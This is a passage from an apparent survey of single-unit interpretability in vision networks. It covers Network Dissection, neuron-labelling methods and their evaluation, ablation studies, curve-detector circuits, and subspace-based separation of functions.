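A network that rotates a layer's activations by $Q$ and then undoes the rotation with $Q^\top$ gives the same outputs as the original. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from the rotated activations without $Q^\top$. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet that was 50.3% accurate on Places365, then retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the ordinary activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A layer can therefore be equally useful for classification whether or not its units match concepts people have names for.

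This is strong evidence against the 2014 claim, at least for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and for concepts in Broden. Zhou and colleagues also found how inspection by eye could have missed the difference. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for the best rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction had a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best unit.

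### Detectors by layer, architecture and training task

To check the labels, Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers the 15 image patches that activated a unit most and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The phrase came either from people who had described the unit earlier or from Network Dissection. The test covered only units for which people had found a description that others accepted. These are the results for the AlexNet trained on Places205:

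| Layer | Units people could describe | Colour | Texture | Object | Human phrase accepted | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Filters in the early layers mostly respond to colours and textures, while those in the later layers mostly respond to objects. The automatic labels are weakest in the first layer, where Broden's vocabulary has few suitable words for edges and stripes. Even in the fifth layer, raters rejected 29% of the labels. Some disagreements between the automatic and human labels are more about how to describe the images than about which images the filter responds to. For example, Network Dissection labelled one fourth-layer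 unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet (a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones), VGG, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that depth helps, but the layers also differ in width, from 256 units in AlexNet to 2,048 in ResNet-152. VGG had the most unique detectors per unit. Width alone had an effect in AlexNet. When Bau and colleagues tripled its fifth layer to 768 units and altered the layers above it, the number of unique detectors rose while accuracy stayed about the same. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

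The training task also mattered. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a kitchen or a bedroom involves recognising the objects in it. Self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels by doing tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received colour as input.

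Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that the rescaling lets a layer's axes rotate more easily during training. Batch normalisation can't determine the number of detectors by itself, because ResNets use it throughout and still had the most.

A unit's label can also change with further training. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet AlexNet on Places365, and 139 of the 256 fifth-layer units kept their concept. Of the other 117, one changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Most of the 117 old and new concepts looked alike in some way, with similar shapes in 47 cases, textures in 31 and colours in 18.

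### Concepts spread over many filters

Network Dissection finds the concept that best fits a given unit. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) started from a concept instead and measured how much better a combination of units detects it than the best single unit. They worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and used the 682 Broden concepts that have pixel labels.

For the single-unit score, they chose the best unit for each concept on one part of Broden and computed its IoU on another part. For the combination, they kept the 0.5% threshold and gave every unit k in the layer a weight $w_k$. The prediction at each position is

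$$M(x; w) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\right),$$

where $A_k(x)$ is the unit's activation at that position and $T_k$ its threshold. The bracket with the double-struck 1 equals 1 if the unit is above threshold and 0 otherwise, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A result above 0.5, which means a positive sum, counts as a detection. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labelled pixels as closely as possible. Suppose that for "dog" the weights came out as 1.2 for a muzzle unit, 0.7 for a fur unit and -1.0 for a grass unit. A position where fur and grass fire gets -0.3 and is rejected, while muzzle and grass together give 0.2, a detection.

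The learned combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer, a share that fell gradually to 75.7% in the fifth. Fong and Vedaldi also trained combinations to decide whether a concept appears anywhere in an image, and these did at least as well as the best single unit for between 85% and 90% of concepts in every layer. These percentages are weaker evidence for combinations than they seem, because a single unit is a special case of a combination, so with enough examples the combination should hardly ever do worse. Most of the failures involved concepts with very few training images or objects covering less than 1% of the picture.

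For some colours, a combination of units did up to four times as well as the best single unit. Across all concepts, the improvement was about two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in self-supervised ones, which suggests that self-supervised networks spread these concepts over more units.

Fong and Vedaldi tested how many units a concept needs by retraining the combinations with only the most heavily weighted units of the fifth layer. Accuracy in marking pixels peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Accuracy in deciding whether a concept was present stopped improving at around 50 units for most categories and around 15 for scenes. The low figures for materials and parts may partly reflect the difficulty of training, since performance on them got worse when more units were available.

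Units were also shared between concepts. Unit 66 in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the pixel task, about 15% of first-layer units were each the best choice for at least 20 concepts. Some sharing is unavoidable there, because that network has 64 first-layer filters for 682 concepts, or more than ten concepts per filter. In the later layers, a substantial fraction of the units were not the best choice for any concept.

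### Why units can be special and still insufficient

The rotation experiment compares units with random directions, and Net2Vec compares them with directions fitted to a concept. Units can match concepts better than random directions do, but less well than fitted directions.

An invented example shows how far apart the two standards are. In a layer of 256 units, let the best direction for "dog" have a weight of 3 on one unit, 1 on each of fifteen others and 0 on the rest. The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the "dog" direction and its main unit is

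$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 15 \times 1^2}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{24}} \approx 0.61.$$

That unit detects dogs imperfectly, and combining it with the other fifteen units would work better. After a random rotation, the closest of the 256 new axes typically has a cosine of only about 0.18 with the "dog" direction. The original unit would pass a lenient cut-off that most of the rotated axes would fail.

In Fong and Vedaldi's combinations of fifth-layer units, units with higher single-unit scores for a concept also tended to have larger positive weights. This correlation was statistically significant for about 82% of concepts in the fifth layer, but only 47% in the first. The natural basis of a late layer is therefore privileged, but its units don't each stand for one concept.

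The combinations behave somewhat like word embeddings, the analogy Szegedy and colleagues had used. Fong and Vedaldi treated each concept's list of weights as a vector and found that the vector for "dog" was closest to those for "cat" and "horse". Subtracting "green" from "grass" and adding "blue" led to "sky".

More recent work searches for directions without starting from units, but still applies Bau and colleagues' standard. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* (2025) learned 512 directions in a ResNet-18. Of these, 407 passed the 0.04 cut-off, and together they detected 269 different concepts.

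### What the detector count misses

A unit can respond consistently to something that Broden has no label for, in which case Network Dissection will either record no detector or give the unit the closest available label. The effect depends on the network, because Broden's objects and scenes suit networks trained on Places, but Broden lacks most of the animal species in ImageNet.

The threshold discards 99.5% of a unit's activations before the scoring starts. Fong and Vedaldi computed the IoU separately for each image and found that the best single unit for "dog" scored exactly 0 on many pictures of dogs, often because no activation in the picture reached the threshold. The dataset-wide score hides these misses, since a large overlap in some images can offset zero overlap in others. Fong and Vedaldi therefore recommend showing examples from the whole range of scores instead of only the best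 ones.

Later methods divide the activation range into bands and look for a description of each. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) does this with segmentation models that can mark the pixels for any term, so it doesn't need a fixed list of concepts. In one band, descriptions based on human annotations had an IoU of 0.077, while those based on four such models had IoUs between 0.189 and 0.269. Detection accuracy was between 0.36 and 0.38 for all of them, so the higher IoU may come as much from different masks as from better descriptions.

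Scores near the cut-off are also uncertain when a concept is rare. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a guarantee for how far an IoU measured on a sample can be from its true value. With probability at least 1 - δ, the error is no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where n counts only the independent examples in which the unit fires or the concept appears. At 95% confidence, keeping the error below 0.04 takes about 1,150 such examples. Choosing the best of 1,197 concepts gives chance more opportunities, and raises the requirement to about 3,400. This is a worst-case bound, so typical errors are smaller, but Broden has on average only 38 images per scene and 140 per texture. Its many pixels don't solve the problem, because neighbouring pixels aren't independent.

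IoU nevertheless compares well with other ways of scoring labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the common mistakes with a unit that fires on pets. The unit responds to pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not to pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If raters see only the images that activate the unit, the label "animal" gets full marks, although it also covers the other three. If they see only images that match the label, "dog" gets full marks, although it misses the cat. IoU gives "animal" a score of 0.5 (3/6), "dog" 0.67 (2/3) and the correct label, "pet", 1.

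They turned this example into two tests. One deletes half of a correct concept's labels at random, and the other adds as many false labels as there are true ones. A sound measure should drop in both. Only 5 of 18 measures passed reliably, including IoU. Zhou and colleagues' method of asking raters about top images failed the test with added labels. On units whose function is known, such as those in a network's final layer, the best measure was the correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the concept. It scored 0.88 at separating right from wrong labels, compared with 0.81 for IoU (1 is perfect). It probably did better because it uses the full range of activations instead of applying a threshold.

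### Labels in free text

Whatever measure it uses, a method that scores filters against a fixed list can only return concepts on that list. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced MILAN, the first system to write open-ended descriptions of single units. They trained a language model on human descriptions of image regions. Given the regions that activate a unit most, MILAN searches for a description that is much more likely for those regions than for images in general, which penalises vague phrases that fit any image. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy* that MILAN's dependence on the collected human descriptions limits its use on other kinds of images.

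CLIP-Dissect, published a year later, needs no labelled images. It compares a unit's activations with a long list of words using CLIP, a model trained to score how well a text matches an image. Some later systems generate descriptions instead. Describe-and-Dissect captions the most activating image regions and has a language model summarise the captions. MAIA gives a language model tools for generating and editing images to run small experiments on the unit. Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat".

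All of these methods label a unit even when it has no clear function. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) therefore adds a threshold to CLIP-Dissect and leaves units below it unlabelled. Labels can also depend on which images are in the test set. Yan and colleagues resampled the images 100 times for units of a ResNet-50 and found that Network Dissection's labels were more stable and concrete than CLIP-Dissect's, which included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

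### How accurate the labels are

The most direct test comes from Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They asked crowd workers whether a unit's label applied to each of 90 images drawn from the whole range of its activations, instead of showing them only the images that activated it most. They then correlated the answers with the unit's activations, correcting statistically for how they had chosen the images. The study covered 100 units in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, with labels from five methods.

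Linear Explanations, restricted to one concept per unit, had the highest average correlation, at 0.19. CLIP-Dissect reached 0.16, and the two systems based on large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, reached about 0.12. Even at 0.19, the label accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the unit's activation. Errors by the crowd workers, who were wrong about 13% of the time in a pilot, lower these correlations, but hardly enough to make good labels score this badly. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the weak results of the language-model systems partly to their reliance on the images that activate a unit most, which leads to descriptions too specific to cover the unit's weaker responses.

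They also scored more methods automatically, replacing the raters with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. On ResNet-50, the correlation for one version of Linear Explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.29 when it could use several concepts per unit (4.4 on average). A single label evidently leaves out much of what these units respond to, as Fong and Vedaldi's results suggest.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, tested labels in the other direction. They fed each label to an image generator and counted how many of the resulting pictures drove the unit above the level that only 1% of ordinary images reach. Four of the methods appear in both studies, with results for late units of ResNet-50:

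| Method | Generated images that activate the unit strongly (Ji and colleagues) | Correlation over all images, scored with SigLIP (Oikarinen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45% | 0.12 |
| MILAN | 46% | 0.09 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 51% | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 58% | 0.19 |

Even the oldest method's labels do far better than the 1% expected by chance, but about half of the pictures fail to activate the unit strongly. Ji and colleagues' own method reached 86%, partly because it skips units without a clear preference and discards labels that do badly on this same test. Without the discarding step, it reached 73%.

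Tests with generated images are biased towards narrow labels. If a unit responds to all cats, pictures generated from "black cat" will activate it just as strongly as pictures generated from "cat", and the test doesn't penalise the narrower label for missing the other cats. This matters for the newest system, described in *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026). A language model proposes a label, an image generator illustrates it, and the language model receives the unit's average activation on the pictures as a score. After ten rounds, the system keeps the highest-scoring label. For about a quarter of the units, the language model had come up with that label itself rather than taking it from the initial list of ImageNet classes.

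Pictures generated from LINE's labels activated the unit more than control images did about 95% of the time, compared with 84% for CLIP-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that this measure doesn't pass both the deleted-label and added-label tests, so they also used SigLIP to compute correlations over ordinary photographs. LINE still ranked first overall, but its correlation was only 0.047.

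That figure isn't comparable with the 0.19 from the crowd workers. For CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50, both Zaigrajew and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP, but the former obtained 0.033 and the latter 0.190. The order of the methods also differs between the studies, since Describe-and-Dissect came out ahead of CLIP-Dissect in Zaigrajew's and behind it in Oikarinen's. How well a method appears to label units thus still depends heavily on how the labels are scored.

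## Removing filters, and rebuilding them by hand

A unit can match a concept closely and still contribute little or nothing to the network's answers if later layers give its output little weight. To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers remove it and measure what gets worse. In the standard method, called ablation, they fix the unit's activation at one value, usually zero, for every image and every position in the feature map, leave the weights unchanged, and test the network again.

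### What ablation can miss

The value used to replace a unit's activation affects the result. Fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes could disrupt later layers even if they made little use of the unit's information. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed increasing numbers of units from networks trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell faster when they replaced each unit's activation with its average than with zero, although the average might seem safer.

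A likely reason is that zero is a common output after a ReLU. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, so its average is 1. Fixing it at 0 changes nothing for nine images in ten, while fixing it at 1 adds a small false signal to those nine. These false signals accumulate when an experimenter ablates hundreds of units at once.

Ablation also underestimates the importance of any unit that has a substitute. Suppose a later unit fires if either of two fur detectors does. Removing either detector alone has no effect, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that fur doesn't matter. Removing both would show that it does. A small effect means only that the network can do without the unit while all the others are in place.

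Training can encourage such substitutes. Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, and these lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units passed the share dropped in training. Retraining after an ablation can also help the network compensate, so people who want smaller networks can delete many units and then recover the accuracy. The experiments below test the networks without retraining them.

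### Selectivity and average accuracy

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether the units that attract researchers' attention, those responding mainly to one class, matter more than the rest. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores (6 - 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

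They then ablated units one at a time in three networks: a fully connected network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. If selective units mattered more, removing them should have raised the test loss more than removing unselective ones (test loss measures error over the whole test set). In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was -0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ResNet, too, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

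A unit that carries a little information about every class scores low on the selectivity index. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which also captures information about several classes, and got similar results. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or synthesising images to excite them, may mislead people about how a network works. But they measured selectivity only for classes, and they acknowledged that the result might not extend to selectivity for features. For example, a unit that responds only to wheels may have modest class selectivity, because it responds to cars, buses and bicycles.

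Their other main finding was that networks that had memorised shuffled labels generally lost accuracy much sooner under ablation than networks trained on true labels. A network can learn a training set whose labels have been shuffled at random, but only by memorising the images, because there is no pattern to find. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on sets with different proportions of shuffled labels, then ablated more and more units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images.

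The difference also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture, trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In a separate set of 192 networks trained with varied settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Robustness to ablation could therefore help engineers choose between networks when they have no labelled images to spare for testing.

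This is weak evidence about whether single units are special. The memorising networks were also more sensitive when Morcos and colleagues added random noise to all the units at once, which disturbs a layer along arbitrary directions. Memorisation seems to make a network fragile to disturbances in any direction.

### The same ablations, class by class

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the single-unit ablations but recorded accuracy separately for each class. It used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on either ImageNet or the 365 scene classes of Places.

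One unit in the fifth layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the units in that layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, but removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

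The gap comes from averaging over classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one of 365 equally common classes by 50 points, average accuracy falls by 50/365, or 0.14 points. If removing another unit lowers accuracy on every class by half a point, the average falls by 0.5 points, more than three times as much, although no class depends heavily on that unit. Judging units by average accuracy therefore favours unselective ones, which have small effects on many classes.

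Zhou and colleagues confirmed this pattern in the Places AlexNet. Like Morcos and colleagues, they found that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy. But removing these units did more damage to accuracy on the class that was hurt most. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights, by contrast, predicted both kinds of damage.

The largest of 365 changes will look substantial even if all of them are noise, so the loss in the worst-hit class needs careful interpretation. With 200 test images per class in Places, if an ablation changed 5% of answers at random from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the worst-hit class would typically lose about 5 points. In ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50 test images for each, it would lose about 10. Losses of 23 or 50 points are far larger than this, but a loss of a few points might be noise.

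A control experiment makes noise an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern. Zhou and colleagues removed random directions instead of units, by applying a random rotation to the layer, setting one of the rotated coordinates to zero and then reversing the rotation. Accuracy on the most affected class fell less than it did when they removed units. The rotation test in Network Dissection showed that units match labelled concepts better than random directions do, and this experiment adds causal evidence that particular classes depend more on units.

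Much of the dispute therefore depends on which outcome is measured. Morcos and colleagues were right that selectivity doesn't predict a unit's effect on average performance, but that is no reason to ignore selective units when studying how a network recognises bedrooms. Averaging across classes is a weaker explanation for the CIFAR-10 results, because with only ten classes, a 50-point loss in one would lower the average by 5 points, which is hard to miss.

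How much a class depends on one unit also varies with the training method. When Zhou and colleagues applied 50% dropout to whole feature maps in AlexNet's fifth layer, removing single units from that layer did much less damage to particular classes, and far fewer of its units matched concepts. Removing units from the fourth layer did more damage than it did without dropout, as if some of the specialisation had moved down a layer. The network's accuracy was 2 points lower.

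### Removing a class's most important units together

Removing several units at once partly avoids the problem of other units substituting for a removed one. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this in a VGG-16 trained on Places. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a given class in the training images, then removed the top-ranked units and tested the network on new images. They measured accuracy at telling the class from all the others, weighting the two sides equally so that guessing gives 50%.

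For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. According to Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, removing the snow unit alone lowers accuracy on the class by 9 to 10%. The results for larger groups were as follows:

| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
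| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All but those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network could hardly recognise a ski resort without 4% of the layer's units, but did almost as well as before when it kept only those units. Across classes, removing a class's top 20 units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

Units important to many classes tended to match labelled concepts more closely than units important to one class or none. This fits the arithmetic above, since snow or a tree can help identify many kinds of scene. A unit can therefore have a clear meaning without being selective for any one class.

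Bau and colleagues found further support in adversarial attacks, which alter an image imperceptibly to make a network misclassify it. One attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom by weakening the responses of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and strengthening those of the bed, head and sofa units. Across more than 1,000 attacked images, the units whose responses changed most were those that had proved important in the ablations to the original class or the false one.

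That a trained network depends on selective units doesn't mean that it had to develop them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this by changing the training instead of the finished network. They trained networks to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \alpha \, SI,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and SI is the average selectivity of the units. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, whereas raising it made all of their networks less accurate. Networks evidently have other ways to recognise classes. The ablations show only which way a particular network ended up using.

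### Switching objects off and on in an image generator

The effect of removing a unit from an image generator is visible in the picture, whereas in a classifier it shows up only as a change in the scores. Bau and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image through a series of convolutional layers. Its units act before the image exists, so they don't detect anything. A "tree unit" is one whose active region tends to coincide with where a tree later appears.

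Bau and colleagues ranked the units in one layer of a church-scene generator by how well they matched trees, then set the top 20 to zero. Across 10,000 generated images, the area covered by trees shrank by 53.3%. Other objects stayed in place, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden the buildings.

They also switched units on. Setting 20 door units to a high activation at a spot on a building usually produced a door there, in a size and style that suited the building. The same activations almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. The effect of the door units therefore depends on what surrounds them, because later layers combine their output with the activations of other units nearby.

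Removing the 20 best tree units from the generator still left almost half of the tree area. In a generator of kitchen images, one unit's peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the image would have a large window, yet the network often drew large windows when that unit was inactive. Bau and colleagues infer that other units can probably draw windows too, which would explain why an ablation may seem weak.

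### Ten curve detectors

Ablation can show that a network uses a unit, but not what the unit computes. The most thorough attempt to establish both concerns ten units that respond to curved lines in 3b, a middle layer of InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose these units as a test case for whether units have meanings at all, because curves are only slightly more complex than the edges that first layers detect and are easy to draw to specification.

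"Curve Detectors" splits the claim that a unit "detects curves" into four parts that need separate evidence. The unit must respond to the curve itself and not to something that often accompanies curves. It must respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and it must have no second, unrelated function. The ten units the paper studies should together cover all orientations.

Activation maximisation produced curves every time, even when Cammarata and colleagues rewarded the procedure for making varied images. But the experiments on top images showed that a unit's strongest responses may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. They therefore looked at the whole activation range of one unit, number 379, which fires in about 11% of cases. Without seeing the activations, one of them sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into four groups: curves in the unit's preferred orientation,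 imperfect curves, curves in other orientations, and images with no curve. The strongest activations came almost entirely from the first two groups.

Strong activations are rare, however, and most of the patches that made the unit fire did so weakly. To allow for this, Cammarata and colleagues weighted each activation by its size, using the expected value

$$E[a] = \int a \, p(a) \, da,$$

where p(a) is how often activation a occurs. If a unit gives 1 on a thousand patches and 50 on ten others, the ten make up only 1% of the cases but a third of the total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's output.

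Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that set the unit off by mistake. They visualised which inputs from the previous layer had made the unit fire, and found faint curves in many of the patches labelled as having no curve. Their explanation may well be right, but it would be circular to count every response without a visible curve as a curve that the labeller missed.

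Synthetic images give a cleaner test because the experimenter knows exactly what they contain. Cammarata and colleagues drew thousands of curves with different radii and orientations. Some raised a unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, but rotating the curve made the response fade smoothly while a unit tuned to the next orientation responded more strongly. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the corner became rounder. One weakness was that barely visible changes in radius or orientation could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

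Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair had reached a similar result in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* by testing single units of an image classifier the way neuroscientists test brain cells. They found many units selective for the curvature of an object's boundary, regardless of the object's position in the image.

This is unusually good evidence that a unit beyond the first layer can have a meaning of its own, but it took months of work on ten units that Cammarata and colleagues had picked because they looked tractable. In slides titled *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 out of 10,000 InceptionV1 units quite well, with around 80% coverage in the early layers.

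### Reading the circuit and writing a copy

If people understand how a unit works, they should be able to build another one. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the curve detectors back through the weights to the first layer. Gabor filters feed units that respond to rough lines, which feed units for cleaner lines and small curves, which feed the curve detectors. At each step, a unit has positive weights for pieces that lie along the shape it detects.

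A simplified unit that detects U-shaped curves shows how this works. It looks at three neighbouring positions and adds up their scores. A line scores +1 if it falls to the right at the left position, is level in the middle, or rises to the right at the right position. On either side, a line that slopes the wrong way scores -1 and a level one scores 0. A U-shaped curve therefore scores 3. A straight level line scores 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, and an upside-down U scores -1 + 1 - 1 = -1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Similarly, the real unit 379 responds weakly to some straight edges, and curves facing the wrong way push it furthest below zero.

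The real circuit has around 50,000 weights, but most of them repeat one pattern. The ten detectors are nearly the same unit at different rotations, as are many of the line units below them, so understanding one rotation is enough to understand the others. This regularity made it possible to write the weights by hand. A short Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, following the circuit's general design without copying the trained values.

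*Curve Circuits* compares the artificial units with the originals on synthetic curves. Their responses are similar across a range of radii and orientations, but the handmade units are less robust to variations in colour and texture. The result is still stronger than a good label because it shows that a stated mechanism is enough to produce the main part of a unit's behaviour, whereas a label only predicts which images will excite the unit. However, matching the originals on drawings is a narrower test than replacing them in the working network, where colour and texture also matter.

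Researchers can also test their understanding of a circuit by predicting what an edit will do and then making the edit. InceptionV1 has separate units for animal heads and necks facing left and facing right. Olah reports that removing the right-facing detector caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

### Curve detectors between the units

Cammarata and colleagues found two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations that the ten units cover. They explained the gaps in part by other units that respond to curves in two orientations. The layer may also represent the missing orientations along directions that mix several units.

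A sparse autoencoder can search for such directions. It takes a layer's activations x and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d,$$

where f usually has many more entries than the layer has units. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of f to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the layer, and the matching entry of f measures how strongly that direction is present.

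In 2024, sparse autoencoders trained on InceptionV1's early layers found additional curve detectors that fill gaps between the known ones. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, into more specific features. Curve detectors are the family with the strongest case for single units, and the ten original units are still curve detectors. But the layer represents some curves only as directions, so a list of units would leave them out.

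### Functions that separate by subspace

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for whole functions rather than the individual features that the autoencoder is used to find. They asked whether two functions can be separate in a network even when the same units take part in both. Their criterion, double dissociation, comes from the study of brain injuries. Two functions are separate if one kind of damage impairs the first and spares the second, while another kind does the reverse.

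The method transforms a layer's activations h into z = Qh and divides z into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. The restrictions on Q define three levels of separation. If Q can only reorder the units, each function must have its own units. If Q can rotate the space, the functions may share units, but their directions must be at right angles. If Q can be any invertible matrix within a limit on distortion, the directions need not be at right angles. After training Q, the experimenter can set one block of z to zero, transform back with $Q^{-1}$ and run the rest of the network.

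Saha and colleagues carried out this ablation in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. In one experiment, a network of 256 units received noisy signals about motion and colour and had to report one or the other, depending on a cue. With an invertible Q, the results were:

| Ablated block | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
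| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

They summarise such results by taking the smaller of the two intended losses and subtracting the larger of the two unintended ones. Here that is 31.4 - 3.6 = 27.8 points, or 0.278 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. Reordering or rotating the units gave values near 0. Random matrices with the same amount of distortion and matrices trained on shuffled targets also failed to separate the tasks, so the method's flexibility alone can't explain the result. Removing the remainder hurt both tasks about equally, so the network was using that part too.

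In the same networks, Saha and colleagues found a single direction that accounted for 77% of the variation in the motion signal, and another that accounted for 76% of the variation in the colour signal. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a point. A direction can therefore follow a property closely, and score well in tests like those of the previous section, even when the network hardly depends on it.

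The evidence for vision networks is of another kind. The abstract describes content and style as separating "under subspace ablation", but Saha and colleagues ablated only recurrent networks. For vision they tested retrieval. They repainted photographs in the styles of various artworks, trained Q to separate what an image shows from how it is painted, and looked up each test image's 99 nearest neighbours within each block. If the separation works, neighbours in the style block should share the image's style much more often than neighbours in the content block do, and the reverse should hold for content. The table gives these ratios, where 1 means no separation:

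| Network | Measure | Reordered units | Rotation | Invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Style | 1.9 | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| | Content | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| ConvNeXt Base | Style | 0.9 | 7.4 | 15.3 |
| | Content | 1.7 | 3.4 | 10.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Style | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| | Content | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

In VGG-13 and ConvNeXt, content and style share units but separate well along directions other than individual units. In ResNet-50 they barely separate at any level, and the other ResNets give similar results. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a form that a linear transformation can't easily isolate. Where the separation works, retrieval shows that content and style lie in different subspaces, but not that the network uses them separately. To test that, they propose removing the content subspace from a vision network and checking whether it gets worse at recognising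 objects while still judging textures correctly.

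## Mathematical arguments about whether single units are special

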